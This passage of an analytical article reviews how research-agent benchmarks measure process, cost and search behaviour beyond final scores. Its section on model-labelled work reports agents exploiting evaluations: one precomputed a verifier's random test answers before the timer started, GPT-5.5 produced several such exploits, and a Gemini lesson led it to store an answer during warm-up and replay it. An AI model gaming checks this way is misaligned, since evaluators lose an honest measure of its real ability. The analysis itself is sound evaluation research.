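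A run with Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 on average, compared with $33.00 for GLM-5.2, $16.50 for GPT-5.5 and about $4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0. These estimates assume full price for all input, so a user with a working cache would pay less. The best of three GPT-5.5 runs, which together cost about $50, scores 0.772 on average, while a single $90 run of Opus 4.7 averages 0.739. GPT-5.5 therefore seems the better buy for someone who can tell which run is best.

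GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar final scores and identical framing scores, but their records differ in almost every other way.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored commits per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of its peak score reached at the first commit | 45% | 84% |
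| Builds per commit | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Drops in score per commit | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Recovery after a drop | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at implementing ideas and Gemini at using feedback, but the claim about feedback is doubtful. Gemini recovered much less well than GPT-5.5 when its score dropped, and it got the higher feedback score mainly because its few commits showed few drops. We would also expect an agent that commits rarely to score lower on execution and higher on feedback control, as in the invented example. Li and colleagues warn that a short run can score high on feedback control without having to recover from anything.

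Gemini also made more builds over the whole run (roughly 19, against 5 for GPT-5.5), so the difference in execution probably isn't only due to commit habits. But the number of builds doesn't measure failures, so an evaluator comparing implementation skill should also count errors per hour or per build.

The process measures also depend on how the evaluator cleans the records. Li and colleagues removed commits that only did bookkeeping, such as updating the journal. For 22 runs, they no longer had enough build data to recalculate execution, so they inferred it from the old rounded score.

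### Early stops, loops and late regressions

Several quite different problems can produce a flat best-so-far curve. Plotting the current score as well distinguishes some of them, and identifying the others requires reading the logs.

| What the agent does | Best score so far | Current score | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | Flat | Flat | No commands after a certain time |
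| Waits for a crashed program | Flat | Flat | Repeated checks of an unchanged log |
| Keeps varying one idea | Flat or tiny steps | Small rises and falls | Very similar code changes |
| Tries new ideas that fail | Flat | Often large drops | Very different code changes |
| Breaks its work near the end | Flat | Falls and stays down | Final score below the peak |

Agents often stopped early in *Beyond Final Scores*, even though the published example of the instructions tells them to use the whole budget and not to stop at the first improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 66 and 70 minutes per task, respectively, although every task allows at least two hours.

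More time doesn't always help. Garikaparthi and colleagues continued the best GPT-5 run on each of ResearchGym's five tasks with another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Reliability was a bigger problem for that agent than the length of its runs. In 15 runs, it beat the strongest existing method once and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Its average score was 39% of the result in the original paper, while the best of three runs averaged 76%. On the task of teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones, its best run reached 80% accuracy and its average was 31%, compared with 87% for the baseline it had been given. The agent first attempted a task's main problem after an average of 99 minutes, ranging from 14 to 252 minutes depending on the task, so its curves start with a long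 stretch at zero.

ResearchGym also describes an agent waiting for a crashed program. Claude Code started a training run whose log file stopped changing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times. It noticed that the time stamp was stuck but decided the output was probably delayed and kept waiting. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for running jobs in parallel, the agent made the opposite mistake. It saw empty logs from three training jobs, assumed they had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

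Repetition is harder to detect, because an agent can give old ideas new names. In more than 20 ResearchGym runs on the image-classifier task, the agents' methods had different acronyms but all combined a small set of trainable weights with a penalty for changing important old ones. Such variants may score slightly differently, which makes the search look more varied than it is.

Late regressions hurt DeepSeek V4 Pro most. It kept only about 80% of its peak score, while the other models in *Beyond Final Scores* kept at least 93%. Its best commits averaged 0.623 and its final submissions 0.502. If each model had submitted its best commit, DeepSeek would have moved from last place to fifth. That gain is an upper limit, because Li and colleagues identified the best commit with verifier scores that the agent didn't have. Still, it suggests that saving and restoring good versions would help this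 model more than better ideas would.

### Which measures go with better results

In the 2026 version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues looked for process measures that predict the final result. They ran six research agents with different search strategies, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent made three 100-step runs per task, for 324 runs in total. The agents shared a code editor and experiment runner, which reduced differences unrelated to the search strategy.

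Twelve measures describe each run. Some cover when the gains came, how many steps failed, how far validation and test results differed, or what the run cost. Others cover how the code changed. For these, a language model for code converts each version into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two versions can be calculated.

The table shows the Spearman correlation of eight measures with improvement on the hidden test. Zou and colleagues also split the tasks in half by how easily the agents had found improvements. An asterisk marks correlations with *p* < 0.05.

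| Measure | All 18 tasks | 9 tasks with frequent gains | 9 tasks with rare gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the best-so-far validation curve | 0.78* | 0.83* | 0.59* |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29* | −0.44* | 0.02 |
| Greatest distance from the starting code | 0.12* | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Number of directions in which the code varied | −0.14* | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Share of the gain made in the second half | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.24* |
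| Number of distinct solution groups per valid step | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Tokens | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Hours | −0.09 | 0.17* | 0.07 |

The area under a run's score curve correlates with its final score largely because both come from the same curve. A run that ends high usually has a large area, whatever the agent did to get there. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue that the correlation is far higher than the overlap alone would produce.

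A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose every run jumps once from 0 to its final score *F*, at a random moment that has nothing to do with the agent's skill. If *U* is the share of the run that remains after the jump, the area is *F* × *U*, and

correlation between log(*F* × *U*) and log *F* = √(*V* / (*V* + 1))

where *V* is the variance of the natural logarithm of *F*, and the 1 is the variance of the logarithm of *U*. The average improvements on FML-bench's 18 tasks give a *V* of about 1.6 and a correlation of 0.79. This isn't a rank correlation like Zou and colleagues' 0.78, so the two numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the overlap could easily account for the whole effect.

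Across all tasks, longer runs tended to have slightly worse results, but they tended to have slightly better ones within each half of the tasks, those with rare gains and the rest. Tasks with rare gains took about 38 hours per run, compared with 21 for the others, and their improvements were smaller. The negative overall correlation therefore reflects differences between tasks and is weak evidence about whether an agent should work longer. Comparing runs only with others on the same task would avoid this problem.

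Agents that found an improvement early tended to do better only on tasks with frequent gains. On other tasks, agents that made more of their progress in the second half of a run tended to finish higher. The two best strategies, The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch, took an average of 16.5 and 9.2 steps to find their first improvement, but their average final improvements were nearly equal, at 0.193 and 0.192.

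The evidence that agents should move far from the starting code in few directions is also weak. The two correlations have *p*-values of 0.039 and 0.011, but with twelve measures one would normally require a value below about 0.004. Neither correlation is significant within either half of the tasks. The software also adds up the numbers for each section of code, so the distance may partly measure a program's length.

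### When a model labels the work

Some questions, such as whether a change contains a new idea, require judging content. Bespoke Labs had a language model read 200 randomly chosen rounds per model from AutoResearchExam and mark those in which the agent only adjusted the settings of an existing method.

| Model | Rounds that only tuned settings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 47.5% |
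| Grok 4.6 | 36.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0% |

Less tuning doesn't necessarily lead to better results, since Astra and Fable 5.1 were close in area under the curve even though Astra had four times the share of tuning rounds. When agents submit may also explain part of the range in tuning shares. Bespoke Labs found that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 sometimes compare several variants privately before submitting one, while GPT-5.6 Sol submits much more often. If two agents each test ten settings, the one that submits every test may record ten tuning rounds, while the one that tests privately may record none.

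Agents that submitted more did not score higher. Across nine models, the correlation between the average number of submissions and the hidden-test area was −0.26. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that submitting often hurts or makes no difference. An agent can also keep improving without new ideas. Muse Spark 1.3 had the largest share of runs that still improved after hour 12, at 79%, and almost half of its rounds were pure tuning.

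The 95% intervals around the tuning percentages extend about 4 to 7 points on either side for most models. They account for sampling error from using 200 rounds, but not for mistakes by the judging model. If the judge often mistakes tuning for a new method when the agent describes its work in ambitious terms, the error will be larger for some models than others, and a bigger sample won't remove it.

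Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in total, into eight categories. Claude classed 111 of them as combinations of known techniques. The researchers then checked every solution Claude had classed as novel and confirmed three. That number may be too low, because they told Claude to choose another category when in doubt and didn't check the solutions it put in other categories.

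Opus 4.8 also classified 16 of the 252 solutions as exploiting the evaluation. In one case, the agent worked out how the verifier generated its random test data, calculated all the answers before the timer started, and then looked them up. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16, more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions. Its best-of-three score of 0.772 and its apparent value for money compared with Opus 4.7 may therefore be partly due to these exploits. The three process measures wouldn't reveal this, because a shortcut that works early and never breaks scores well on all of them.

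### Changing what the agent does

A process measure explains performance only if changing the behaviour it measures changes the result. Correlations can't establish this, but several of these studies also ran experiments.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents learn from earlier work in the same run. They took a program from near the middle of a run and had two agents continue from it, one with its history and notes and the other with only the code, without comments. On 32 tasks, the agent with its history made a better next commit for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat-2.0). For Kimi K2.7 Code, its next commit was worse by 0.013.

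The history usually helped because it recorded dead ends and good settings, but it could also preserve a mistake. On one task, DeepSeek had tried a better algorithm once, measured it as slow and abandoned it. The fresh agent tried it again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

In another experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others of the same type. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking the rules, verifying results and returning to an earlier version when a change failed. On 19 tasks, its average score rose by 0.093, and runs scoring zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. This supports the diagnosis that DeepSeek was losing points through poor control of its own work, although the lessons contained other advice. Gemini's average fell by 0.017, and one of its lessons led it to store an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test.

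A harness can also enforce such habits. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 revise Claude Code's instructions and rules for LongCat-2.0, based on its runs on three system-optimisation tasks. The new rules required the agent to find out what the verifier rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system-optimisation tasks, but did not clearly improve on other kinds of task. Since all the rules changed together, it is unclear how much each one contributed.

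Zou and colleagues tested an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that changes strategy when its progress stalls. It starts by keeping only changes that improve the validation score. If the normalised improvement grows by no more than 0.025 over 50 steps, it switches to developing up to three different approaches side by side. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents. The advantage is small, and part of AdaptiveSearch's later guidance uses distances from the earlier runs on the same 18 tasks, which helped it. It should be tested on new tasks before anyone concludes that stalled progress is a good signal to change strategy.

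Hints can show whether an agent lacks ideas or fails to carry them out. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in earlier runs into a one-sentence hint for each of 22 tasks, then gave the hints to Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 in short runs of 200 turns. Opus 5's average reward rose from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full run, and Muse's rose from 0.403 to 0.447, compared with 0.449. The hints provided 70% of the gain from a full run for Opus 5 and almost all of it for Muse, which suggests that these agents spend much of a long run finding out what works.

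GPT-5 gained less from hints in ResearchGym. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the main idea of the paper it was trying to match, it didn't beat the existing baselines. On the reinforcement-learning task, it understood the idea and planned a suitable program to generate extra training data, but the program never produced any. The agent's main problem was execution, so a flat stretch in its curve more likely means a broken experiment than a shortage of ideas.
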